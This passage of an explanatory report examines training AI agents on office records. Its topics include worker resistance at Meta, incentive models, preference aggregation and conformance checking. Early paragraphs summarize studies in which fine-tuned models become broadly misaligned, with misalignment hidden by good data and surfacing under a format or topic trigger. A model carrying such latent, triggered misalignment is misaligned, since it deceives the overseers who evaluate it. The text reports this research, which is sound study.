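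Models vary greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero. The two newest models were the least affected, although the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's network to change its behavior much. Ministral also became less capable, which could account for part of its score.

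These training sets are very different from ordinary office records. Researchers usually filled them with bad answers, often by instructing another model to write them, whereas most of a purchasing log is good work and its errors are often mundane. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on data that people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. They also found that the effect depended on the proportion of bad data, and that 200 good examples could reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment dropped sharply after 40, and suggests that the phenomenon may be brittle and superficial.

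However, good data can hide the misalignment a model learns from bad data without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations in the training data. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code, 22 percent of the answers were misaligned. Some misalignment remained under this prompt even with only 5 percent insecure code.

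Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is closer to the miscoded foreign purchases, because all the flaws occur in one kind of case. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model behaved normally when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the person said they were bored on a fishing trip.

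None of these experiments used a real office log, and a wrong accounting code is much less sinister than a poisoned recipe. The experiments give little reason to expect clerks' honest mistakes to make a model malicious. Records of staff deceiving customers or evading safeguards would be more worrying, because they more closely resemble the bad conduct in the experiments. The proportion of flawed records may also be a poor guide to the danger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to the effect and concluded that dividing the data into good and bad misses important differences.

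A few bad answers from the purchasing model would not show that the flaws in the log had caused them. In *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9 percent of the time by the usual measure. Another team had measured 4.0 percent after training on insecure code. To check whether the flaws were the cause, the company could train a second model on a corrected copy of the log and ask both models the same questions, including some about foreign purchases and some in the format of the purchasing software.

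## How employees respond when their work trains AI

In the examples so far, the clerks kept working as usual while the company collected their records. Real employees may learn what the records are for and change what they say or do. If Ana thinks a model trained on her work will replace her, she has little reason to teach it well.

Ana could leave her best tricks out of an interview. The interviewer would struggle to tell this from ordinary forgetting, since even the trauma surgeons who cooperated willingly left out most of their decision steps. This withholding would damage elicited rules and any recorded skill that relied on her spoken explanation. It would largely leave the traces intact, because the log still records what she does.

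Ana and Ben could also discuss doubtful suppliers by phone instead of in the company's chat. The chat log would then be missing those conversations without looking incomplete. An interviewer could still ask about the calls, but people who moved a conversation to avoid being recorded may not want to describe it.

Staff might also change how they work while they are being recorded. Suppose they usually get a second approval for 80 of 100 large purchases, but get one for all 100 while the company is recording. An approver might also leave each request open for ten minutes so that she seems to have read it. This mostly makes traces less reliable, though people can give an interviewer a tidied account too. A model trained on those 100 purchases would learn the policy, which is a benefit, but it could also learn to hold urgent orders until Monday for a second approval. Delays before an approval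 would also no longer be a sign that the approver had doubts.

Employees who refuse to take part can damage both sources, and the damage depends heavily on who refuses. In the accounting-code example, the model learned the right code for foreign purchases when Chloe, who knew it, had handled 90 of the 150. If Chloe opts out and the company removes her records, only the other clerks' 60 wrong codes remain, and the same model will miscode every foreign purchase.

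Software can log experts' clicks without the cooperation that an interview requires, so an employer might expect unhappy staff to affect traces less than interviews. Meta tested that expectation in 2026, when it began recording its own employees.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots for AI training, as Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune. The company called the program the Model Capability Initiative. The software covered work-related apps and websites, according to Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*.

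Meta wanted to build agents that could operate a computer as people do, but said in an internal announcement that AI models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, envisioned agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta said it would not use the data collected from employees in performance reviews.

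When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered that nobody could on a work laptop. Others worried that the tool could observe them in Gmail, and he suggested they might avoid checking personal email on their work computers. That was sensible privacy advice, but it also amounted to telling staff to do some things where the tool would not record them.

Platformer reported that European privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from installing the tool in Europe. But it could still pick up messages between American employees and colleagues in other countries, and HR Grapevine (2026) reported that this raised questions under the European Union's data protection law.

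Staff grew more suspicious because Meta confirmed in the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10 percent of its workforce. Some employees feared that their data would help build systems to replace them, and others feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents or credit card details. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, defended recording employees instead of contractors. He told staff that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average smarter than the contractors it could hire, according to leaked audio quoted in *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the University of Georgia's copy of a WIRED report.

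By June, 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the program, and Meta began letting staff pause the tracking for 30 minutes at a time (The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*). Employees could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material or if their home internet was too slow. Meta also said it would summarize activity instead of recording the exact words people typed (heise online's *After protests*). A summary is less likely to contain a password, but it probably loses detail that a developer would want for training.

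The concessions didn't satisfy the protesters, and the petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures. Later in June, an employee reported that data from the program was accessible across the company, and Meta paused the collection. Quartz (2026) reported that one employee wrote of being "incensed" that the company hadn't locked down the data as promised. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. Bosworth later said that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and that there had been no outside breach.

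In the same interview, which The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* describes, Bosworth said the program had been gathering too much of the same thing, and gave this as the reason for the wider opt-outs. The explanation is plausible, though convenient for a company facing a staff revolt. Training needs variety, and a thousand more clicks on the same dropdown menu would add very little. If he is right, Meta could lose many of its employees' recordings with little harm to training, provided that the people who opted out weren't the ones doing unusual work.

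In mid-September 2026, Meta still had the program suspended but had not canceled it, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them (Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026)).

Meta's employees responded mainly by protesting and demanding a way to opt out. The press accounts don't establish whether anyone also slowed down, tidied up their work or moved it to a personal phone. If some did, Meta might have trouble telling from the recordings.

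### What workers say they would do

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how employees react to learning that their work can train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and randomly showed each worker one of two animated videos about two minutes long.

Both videos described AI that handles customer service, files expense reports and makes slides. Unlike the control video, the other also explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees, for example by analyzing the mouse and keyboard inputs of someone filing an expense report. It ended by telling viewers that the data they produce every day can teach AI some of their skills. Viewers of this version answered 1.5 of three questions about the role of workers' data correctly, compared with 1.0 in the control group.

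The researchers asked participants about up to five ways of sharing knowledge with an employer. They asked everyone about giving a recorded demonstration, writing detailed documentation and accepting more monitoring. They also asked about sharing work-related information from personal messages and from participants' own AI prompts, if participants had such information there. About 60 percent did in each case. People who had seen the video about workers' data were unwilling to meet a 35 percent higher share of these requests than the control group. This is a relative increase, so if the control group had been unwilling to meet 20 percent of the requests, the video group would have been unwilling to meet 27 percent.

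Cullen and colleagues also asked how people would behave if their employer monitored their work. The group that had seen the video about workers' data scored 19 percent higher on an index of working more slowly, doing worse work and avoiding monitored systems, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey therefore gives better evidence that people would hold back demonstrations and documentation than that they would distort their everyday traces, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out distortion.

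These results measure intentions, which people stated minutes after watching a video on the subject. Participants earned money from surveys, so the researchers also asked a question with more at stake, whether they could use that day's answers to develop an AI that takes surveys. Most people in both groups agreed, and those who had seen the video about workers' data were only about 3 percent less willing, a marginally significant difference. This suggests that people might withhold less than they say they would. But sharing one survey is much less risky than training a replacement for one's main job, and a two-minute animation is a milder warning than 8,000 layoffs.

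### Why withholding can be rational

Cullen and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which withholding knowledge is a sensible response. A company employs several workers over two periods. It can't see how much each of them knows, so it can't make pay depend on how much they share. What they share in the first period trains an AI, and in the second period the company can use the AI in any position it leaves empty. That weakens the workers' bargaining position when they negotiate their next wage.

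A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the problem. Suppose that Ana and Ben each do work worth 100 a year, and that each is paid half of what the company would lose without them. If v is the value of a clerk's work and α is what the AI could produce at that clerk's empty desk, then

> wage = ½ (v − α)

Without AI, α is 0 and each clerk earns 50 a year. If both clerks share everything in the first year, then in the second year the AI can produce 60 at a desk with no clerk, and each clerk's wage falls to 20. The company can pay them less because it could replace them, even if it never does.

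Suppose Ana holds back 40 percent of what she knows. The AI can then produce only 50, so her second wage is 25 instead of 20, and her first wage doesn't change because she has already agreed to it. Ben has the same incentive. But if both hold back, their first-year output falls to 60 each, and a company that expects this pays each of them 30. The AI then produces 30, and each clerk earns 35 in the second year, when they no longer have any reason to withhold. Over two years each earns 65, less than the 70 they would have earned if both had shared everything. Yet neither can do better by being the only one to share, since that would improve the AI and lower their own second wage.

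Giving each clerk ownership of their own data removes the reason to withhold. If Ana and the company can't agree on terms, the company loses her data as well as her labor, but it can still use Ben's data. Suppose an AI trained on Ben's data alone produces 40. Ana's second-year pay, including anything she gets for her data, is then half of 60, or 30. Each clerk's data weakens the other's bargaining position, and neither takes that into account when selling.

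If the clerks own the data and bargain as a group, a company that fails to reach a deal with them has neither clerks nor AI, so the clerks can again get half of everything.

| Situation | Each clerk's pay over two years | Company's profit over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or a ban on recording | 100 | 200 |
| AI, and the clerks don't know about it | 70 | 260 |
| AI, and both clerks withhold | 65 | 190 |
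| Each clerk owns their own data | 80 | 240 |
| The clerks own the data together | 100 | 200 |

When both clerks withhold, even the company does worse than it would without AI, so it could gain by promising not to train on their work, if the clerks believed the promise. In this example, collective ownership does no more than restore the original result, because the AI never does better than a clerk. Where AI does raise output, Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership leaves both the company and the workers better off than they would be without AI.

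Among survey participants who had learned how their data could train AI, 70 percent supported a right to sell their own data, more than supported a ban or collective sales. Whether choosing that right would be a mistake depends on how similar the workers' knowledge is. In the model, one worker's data can partly substitute for another's. But if Ana handled only domestic purchases and Ben only foreign ones, her records would be of little use in replacing him, and selling them would do him less harm. The model also leaves out disagreements within the group. For example, a clerk with rare expertise might not want to split the proceeds equally with 50 colleagues.

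US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates, so either kind of ownership would need a contract or a new law. Bargaining as a group has some precedent. In 2023, the American screen actors' union won contract language that stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

The September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital* is labeled "preliminary and incomplete". Song and colleagues (2026) report that the project also includes a field experiment, which could be better evidence of what workers do than their survey answers.

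### Sharing with people and sharing with AI

Employees might object to sharing their knowledge with anyone. To separate this from objections to AI, Song and colleagues randomly told each of their 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing or human resources that either other professionals or AI systems would reuse their material. In the simulated task for salespeople, for instance, a customer wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants checked the skill that the language model drafted, then decided whether to let an organization reuse it.

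Thirty of the 31 people asked to let other professionals reuse their knowledge agreed (96.8 percent), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to let AI reuse it (76.7 percent). People who shared with AI expected to lose more control over their knowledge and more of the influence that came with their expertise. When they explained their decisions, people sharing with other professionals tended to mention helping others, while those sharing with AI worried about losing control and being replaced.

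In return, participants wanted credit and continued control, meaning they could correct the material, limit its use or withdraw it later. They expected both to increase their willingness to contribute, with a larger increase when the recipient was an AI. They didn't all want the same kind of credit, and some preferred to stay anonymous. So a company that automatically put Ana's name on a skill might discourage her from contributing.

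The result depends on very few people. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 59 to 88 percent for sharing with AI and 84 to 99 percent for sharing with people. If the recipient made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would arise about 2.6 percent of the time (p = 0.026). If one more person had agreed to share with AI, the p-value would have been about 0.053, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The study was also too small to detect modest differences in which materials people released.

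The participants were college-educated volunteers who received $10 for about an hour of simulated work. The skill came from an invented case, so they didn't risk annoying a real manager by refusing or endangering anyone's job by agreeing. Song and colleagues added a second decision, about contributing to an actual repository, and got broadly similar results. Even so, the finding that three-quarters agreed to let AI use their work is hard to compare with the revolt at Meta, because people in the study had seen exactly what they would be sharing, could correct it, and could say no.

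### Paying in credit

A trial now under way tests whether credit makes employees more willing to train AI. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered it in July 2026 in *Creating AI Coworkers*. An unnamed large consulting firm is inviting around 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI coworkers, agents that each employee trains on their own knowledge. COLLEAGUE.SKILL, by contrast, lets one person build a skill from another's messages.

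The firm randomly picks half of the teams and tells their employees that the agents they create can earn them recognition, career advancement, and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The other teams don't get these incentives or hear about them. The firm also tells a random half of all employees that it may combine similar agents and share any credit in proportion to each person's contribution. It tells the rest that it won't combine agents, so they compete to have the best one.

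The main outcome is whether an employee signs up. The survey also includes a question about whether that decision would depend on how many similar colleagues create an agent. This matters in the simplified model because Ana's refusal protects her much less if Ben, who knows most of the same things, has already agreed. She might then sign up too, to avoid being the only one without credit.

The registry entry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of July 2027, and gives no results. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect only 10 to 20 percent of those invited, or about 500 to 1,000 people, to answer the survey. Those who answer may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

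Credit could also increase the number of agents without improving the knowledge in them. A consultant who wants a promotion could sign up and supply only what is already in the firm's handbook. The trial will measure the time employees spend on training and the data they supply, which should reveal the laziest contributions. It would be much harder to detect someone who spends hours on an agent but leaves out the one trick clients pay for.

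## Whose intentions the model ends up serving

A company whose employees cooperate still has to decide whose aims the model should serve. Suppose a small supplier asks the purchasing desk to pay an invoice after 10 days instead of the usual 60. The finance committee that wrote the payment policy wants to hold on to cash. The head of the desk wants reliable suppliers, and Ana, the clerk handling the request, wants to clear her queue by five. The developer who picked the training records wants a model that agrees with past decisions. The supplier needs the money for wages, and the company's customers, who don't appear in the log, want their goods on time.

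Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes AI alignment as a delegation problem that may involve many principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organization that deploys the agent, its operator and the end user, and treats ranking their interests as a governance choice that engineering alone can't settle. That list has no obvious place for the supplier, or for Ana once the agent has taken over her work.

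A model trained by imitation repeats actions without adopting anyone's intentions. Those actions help some people and hinder others, so the company can end up serving one group's aims even though nobody chose that group.

### Instructions, preferences and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished six things an AI system's behavior could be made to match. The table applies them to the case of the supplier who offers to bill a $14,000 order as two $7,000 invoices.

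| Aligned with | The agent does | With the two invoices, it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what someone told it to do | accepts them, since neither is above $10,000 |
| Expressed intentions | what that person meant | gets a second approver, since the rule's author wanted a check on large payments |
| Revealed preferences | what people's behavior suggests they prefer | accepts them, if staff usually did |
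| Informed preferences | what people would want if they were rational and informed | might refuse, if staff would stop splitting orders once they understood the risk |
| Interests | what is objectively best for someone | weighs the company's risk of fraud against the cost of a delay |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | also considers what the company owes to other people |

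An elicited rule with no reason attached is an instruction. If the interviewer also records the rule's purpose, the agent has some basis for following the intention behind it. Traces are evidence of revealed preferences, the category in which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) places inverse reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that methods which try to remove people's cognitive biases are attempts to recover informed preferences. Neither rules nor traces settle what is in anyone's interests or what is right, but an interviewer can at least ask people about both.

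Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences because goals are hard to infer from actions, people choose things that harm themselves or others, and people adapt to bad conditions. If Ana asked for a backup approver for years and then gave up, her recent records would show no sign that she wants one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that what people click on is not enough to align a system with their values.

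Office records are even weaker evidence of preferences than a shopper's purchases, because employees spend their organization's money and work to deadlines set by others. An employee who skips an approval may be doing what she prefers, what she was told to do, or what the software made easiest.

Gabriel also appeals to the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do can't establish what anyone ought to do, since the people could be mistaken. A company whose AI learns from behavior still has to decide whose behavior to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly. If it approves of how its staff work, it can reasonably have the AI copy them, but it needs a reason to approve besides the fact that they work that way.

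### A log as a weighted vote

Suppose that two teams handle requests for early payment. The central team makes 80 percent of the decisions and refuses 90 percent of the requests it gets. The regional team makes the other 20 percent and grants 90 percent, because its suppliers are mostly small firms that can't wait 60 days. The share of refusals in the combined log is

> 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

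or 74 percent. The table shows what different models would do if they could not distinguish the requests in any other way.

| Who decides | Central requests refused | Regional requests refused | Agreement with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 90% | 10% | |
| Model without the team, samples | 74% | 74% | 62% |
| Model without the team, takes most probable | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Model with the team, samples | 90% | 10% | 82% |
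| Model with the team, takes most probable | 100% | 0% | 90% |

If the developers leave out the team and the model takes the most probable action, it refuses everyone. The regional team could not have prevented this by being more generous, because even if it had granted every request it handled, 72 percent of the decisions in the log would still be refusals.

Each decision has equal weight, so people who make more decisions have more influence. If both teams have five clerks, a central clerk has four times the influence of a regional one, perhaps only because a refusal takes less time to process. The suppliers have no influence because they make none of the decisions. Suppose each refusal saves the company $100, costs a regional supplier $1,000 and costs a central supplier nothing. Over 100 requests, refusing everyone saves the company $10,000 and costs the 20 regional suppliers $20,000 in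 total. The company might decide that its suppliers' losses are not its concern, but that decision can't be derived from the log.

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on people's comparisons of two answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. If 80 percent of its users come from high-income families, most feedback will favor other content over information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on that feedback would give the majority slightly better answers but would not tell low-income students about the grants they need.

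Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard training method ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score is the probability that people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The score depends on how often people prefer an answer but not on how much it matters to them. They also showed that people who know this may have an incentive to misstate their preferences. To address these problems, they have the model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal that something missing from the data divides the people who gave feedback.

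According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary without information about who expressed them. The desk's log, for example, would contain 74 percent refusals whether the two teams had opposite practices or every clerk refused about three-quarters of requests.

Adding the team to the log fixes this example, but the smaller team can still be at a disadvantage. In training, the model's total error is roughly

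> 0.8 × (error on central decisions) + 0.2 × (error on regional decisions)

so an improvement on central decisions counts four times as much. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, proved that equal weight for every record leads a model to favor the most common behavior, even when each behavior belongs to a different kind of situation. A robot that sees many demonstrations of opening a drawer and few of moving a slider may learn only the drawer.

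Developers can give rare records more weight, but Parekh and colleagues found drawbacks in every automatic way of choosing the weights. The best balance depends partly on how accurately the developers want the model to learn each behavior. At the purchasing desk, they would have to decide how much each team's practice matters. If they leave the team out of the model's inputs and weight the two teams equally, refusals make up exactly 50 percent of the weighted records. Any small change to the weights would then lead the model to approve every request or refuse every request.

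Pooling can also produce behavior that suits nobody. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, give the example of two expert drivers, one who cares most about speed and another who cares most about safety. A model trained on both may drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, and do poorly on both speed and safety. They prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their worst case, some other way of acting beats the pooled model on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible score.

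Their solution is to find the situations in which the experts acted differently, keep those records separate, and pool the rest. For example, the desk could pool its accounting codes but keep each team's early-payment decisions separate. The method produces one model per expert, so the company still has to choose which model to use for each supplier.

The teams might also disagree less than the log suggests. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), groups of three people judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts. For 79.4 percent of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer. A dataset that keeps only the winning answer would not show this. A log likewise records only what a clerk did. The central team might have been happy to pay small regional firms early, but it rarely dealt with any.

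### Choosing the top performers

A developer might copy only the best employees. Whoever decides how to measure "best" then has more influence over the model than most of the staff.

Some methods for combining good and bad examples assume that this choice is easy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) treats all demonstrators as mixing the same optimal behavior and the same poor behavior in different proportions. This assumption may be reasonable for people learning to operate a machine. If a developer applied the method to the two payment teams, it would have to treat one team's policy as a lack of skill.

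*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes what happened when an insurance company's measure differed from its goal. The company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were paid too little but usually kept quiet when they were paid too much. Staff often couldn't tell from the doctor's statement which of two operations the patient had had, and writing to ask would have hurt another target, the share of claims paid within two days. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

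A model trained on the decisions of the clerks with the fewest complaints and the fastest payments would learn to overpay. It would do well on the measures the managers chose, but they may not have wanted it to overpay.

Kerr thought managers were often too fond of simple numbers, but he also suspected that they were sometimes hypocrites who got the behavior they wanted, whatever they claimed. He distinguished official goals, which are vague enough to offend no one, from operative goals, which specify what an organization will give up to get what it wants. If the purchasing desk's managers praise fast clerks and never ask about second approvals, the clerks who skip approvals may be doing what the managers want. A model that copies those clerks would then serve the managers' operative goal over the written policy.

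Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so rewarding one while hoping for the other can make sense. If they are right, choosing a model's training records by the rewarded measure is riskier than rewarding people by it. A clerk praised for speed may still worry about fraud, but a developer who keeps only the fastest clerks' records could discard much of the evidence of that worry.

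Economists have a related result about jobs in which only some tasks are easy to measure, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Paying teachers for their students' test scores can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. By the same reasoning, the desk might do better to remove only the clearly bad records than to train on records from the fastest tenth of its clerks. Customer support has this problem too. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) measures productivity as issues resolved per hour, which doesn't cover everything a customer cares about.

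The American bank Wells Fargo shows how misleading a measure can be. Investors praised it for selling several products to each customer, and its branch staff were under heavy pressure to meet sales goals. In 2004, the bank's own investigators recommended abolishing those goals, but no action followed, according to Fortune (2017). Staff opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorized (Observer-Reporter's *Wells Fargo board faults aggressive culture for scandal*). If the bank had trained an AI sales agent on the employees who opened the most accounts, those employees would probably have included some who opened accounts without authorization. The investors and executives who liked the sales figures would have shaped the agent without any say from customers.

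### Two readings of front-line discretion

The company could drop rankings and train the model on behavioral traces from all its staff. Whether this serves the people who wrote the policy depends on why staff depart from the policy.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a favorable interpretation. They compare an AI system's objective to a contract, which almost always has gaps. The people writing a contract can't foresee everything, writing down every case would cost too much, and some facts are impossible to verify. Sometimes the parties also leave a question for a court to settle later. For example, a contract might pay a worker to carry boxes across a room without mentioning a vase in the way. The worker would walk around the vase because custom and the law supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

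On this view, the purchasing policy is an incomplete contract and Ana fills its gaps. If the people who wrote it had thought about a factory sitting idle on a Friday afternoon, they might have written the exception themselves. The log would then be a better guide to their intentions than the policy, but still an incomplete one, because the right way to fill a gap depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless perhaps the vase was sacred.

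The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave both this interpretation and a less flattering one in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that their decisions together effectively become public policy. These workers need discretion because their cases are too complicated for a fixed procedure, and because the public wants both impartiality and compassion. More rules don't necessarily help. Police officers could not make an arrest for every offense they saw, and welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the basic ones.

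But Lipsky also thought that these workers have interests of their own. They have too many cases and too little time, and they want to avoid danger and unpleasantness, so they develop shortcuts that their managers often haven't approved. At best, the shortcuts are a fair way to handle people in bulk, but at worst they amount to favoritism and stereotyping. Prison guards, for example, filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean a dirty look. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, summarizes the danger as routines that "reroute the intended direction of policy".

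The less flattering interpretation matters more when a machine copies the work. If the central team refuses early payment mainly because refusing takes one click and approving requires a form, the refusals are a way to cope with a long queue. An agent could fill in the form in seconds, but if it copied the team, it would keep turning suppliers away to save effort it doesn't need to save.

The two interpretations can both be true of the same shortcut. Lipsky observed that practices that break an agency's policy may be necessary for the agency to function at all. Later research often portrays front-line staff as well-meaning people coping with dilemmas, according to a literature review by Chang and Brewer (2022). That is some reason to give staff the benefit of the doubt, but good intentions don't show that a particular shortcut serves the policy.

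The company could check whether staff make exceptions to serve the policy's purpose or their own convenience. In the earlier example, staff skipped the second approval on 18 of 30 large purchases on Friday afternoons. Suppose 15 of the 30 were urgent. If staff skipped the approval on 14 of the urgent purchases and 4 of the others, they were probably using judgment. If they skipped it on 9 of each, urgency made no difference. The log doesn't record urgency, so someone would have to reconstruct it from emails or the factory's schedule.

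Changes in workload also provide evidence. If the desk hires two more clerks and the exceptions largely disappear, although just as many urgent orders come in, the staff were probably making exceptions to save time. This test is less clear when a long queue is itself a good reason for an exception, as when a clerk on a busy day handles the riskiest payments first. Knowing who did the extra work also helps. A clerk who spends an hour arranging an early payment for a struggling supplier is not doing it for convenience, but could be doing a favor for a friend. The company could check by comparing how the clerk treats similar suppliers.

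Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that somebody must have the authority to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation. If the company trains on the whole log without checking it, it gives that authority by default to whoever happened to be working while the software was recording.

### Whose aims an elicited rule carries

Elicited rules can be just as one-sided. If the company interviews only the head of the central team about early payments, the rule will probably be to refuse them. The regional team, which had 20 percent of the influence over a model trained on the log, would have none. Companies building expert systems often put forward someone from head office to be interviewed, and the same choice today would favor the central team.

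The interviewer also influences the rules by choosing which remarks to write down, and whoever approves the rules can change them further. The head of the desk might explain that they pay small firms early if the firms might otherwise collapse, and a lawyer might delete this because other suppliers could demand the same treatment. After enough such edits, the rules may state the official goals that Kerr described and omit the trade-offs the company actually makes.

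In the early 20th century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor turned workers' knowledge into rules by sending managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record each stage of every job. The Straits Times column calls this a power grab, because managers then used what they had learned to tell workers how to do each task and how long to take. Workers in some workplaces went on strike. The rules drew on the workers' knowledge but served the managers. Taylor's managers learned largely by watching, but a company can use either traces or interviews to write rules that the people it learned from would reject.

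Checking the rules may not help if the same person provides them and sets the standard. Weber and Taneja designed their system to follow one professional's standards, and that professional also helped define the six qualities used to score the agent's work, such as whether an answer reflects the professional's style of decision-making. In a small trial scored by a language model, the average rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1 after the system had processed the professional's methods. The rise suggests that the agent came closer to what this professional wanted, but it provides no evidence about whether colleagues, clients or the employer wanted the same thing.

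### Who can object, and on what record

When the agent refuses a supplier's request, the supplier may want to dispute the decision. If the agent followed an elicited rule, the company can show the supplier the rule and its reason, and name the person who supplied it. The supplier can then reply that the reason doesn't apply. For example, if the rule exists to keep cash in the bank, the supplier can point out that a $300 invoice makes little difference. If the agent learned from traces, the company may be able to say only that staff usually refused such requests, without giving a reason the supplier could dispute.

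If the agent looks up stored cases, the company can show them to the supplier, who might point out that they all came from the central team. If the model learned the cases in training, someone could repeat Collier's test from St George's, but only with access to the model, which a supplier is unlikely to have.

The people a rule affects can challenge it only if they can read it. The penalties at St George's were written into a program, and applicants did not know they existed. Rules can also mislead when nobody follows them. A regional supplier who suspects unequal treatment would learn more from the log, which shows the two teams' refusal rates, than from a policy that promises to consider every request on its merits.

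Employees and managers also need a record. The regional team can object to a rule it reads in a draft, but it may not find out what a model has learned until its suppliers start calling. Weber and Taneja's design addresses part of this problem by recording each authorization and making every model update traceable to a specific correction or observed human decision. A manager could use those records to find out why the agent had changed. However, the corrections come from the directing professional, so a client who disagreed would have to persuade that person first.

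Companies should also be careful about treating silence as agreement. The insurance company in Kerr's article heard from customers it had underpaid and almost never from those it had overpaid. Lipsky noted that people who challenge a public agency risk being seen as troublemakers, and that the risk is greatest for people who are poor or who differ in race or language from most of the staff. A small supplier that depends on one large customer may also be reluctant to complain. If the desk corrected its model only after complaints, the model would gradually come to suit the suppliers who could safely complain.

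The company also needs to decide whose objections can change what the agent does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with the authority to give it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. A submissive purchasing agent would pay early whenever a supplier, or a fraudster posing as one, insisted. A corrigible agent could pass a genuine supplier's complaint to someone with the power to overrule the agent, if the company has said who that is.

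## Asking people about what the record shows

Without waiting for suppliers to complain, the company can compare its log with its written policy, pick out cases where the two differ, and ask the people involved what happened. The interviewer can then raise cases that staff might not have mentioned and learn reasons that the log lacks. With those answers, the company can decide which departures from policy to keep, and test the model on difficult cases before letting it spend money.

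### Comparing the log with the policy

The earlier hospital example of conformance checking used a map drawn from the log itself, so it could flag only what was unusual. Analysts can instead use a map of how the work should go. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main methods. The first turns the map into rules, such as that one step must follow another, and counts how many each case breaks. The second replays each case on the map and notes where the map doesn't allow the next step. The third, alignment, is the current standard. It finds the permitted sequence closest to what happened and lists the steps that are missing or extra.

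At the purchasing desk, the permitted sequence for a large purchase is request, first approval, second approval, order. Suppose that a purchase has no second approval, and that each missing or extra step costs 1. The best alignment costs 1. The worst one matches nothing, so it counts three recorded steps as extra and four prescribed steps as missing, for a cost of 7. The purchase's fitness, a measure of how well it follows the map, is then

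> 1 − (cost of best alignment / cost of worst alignment) = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86

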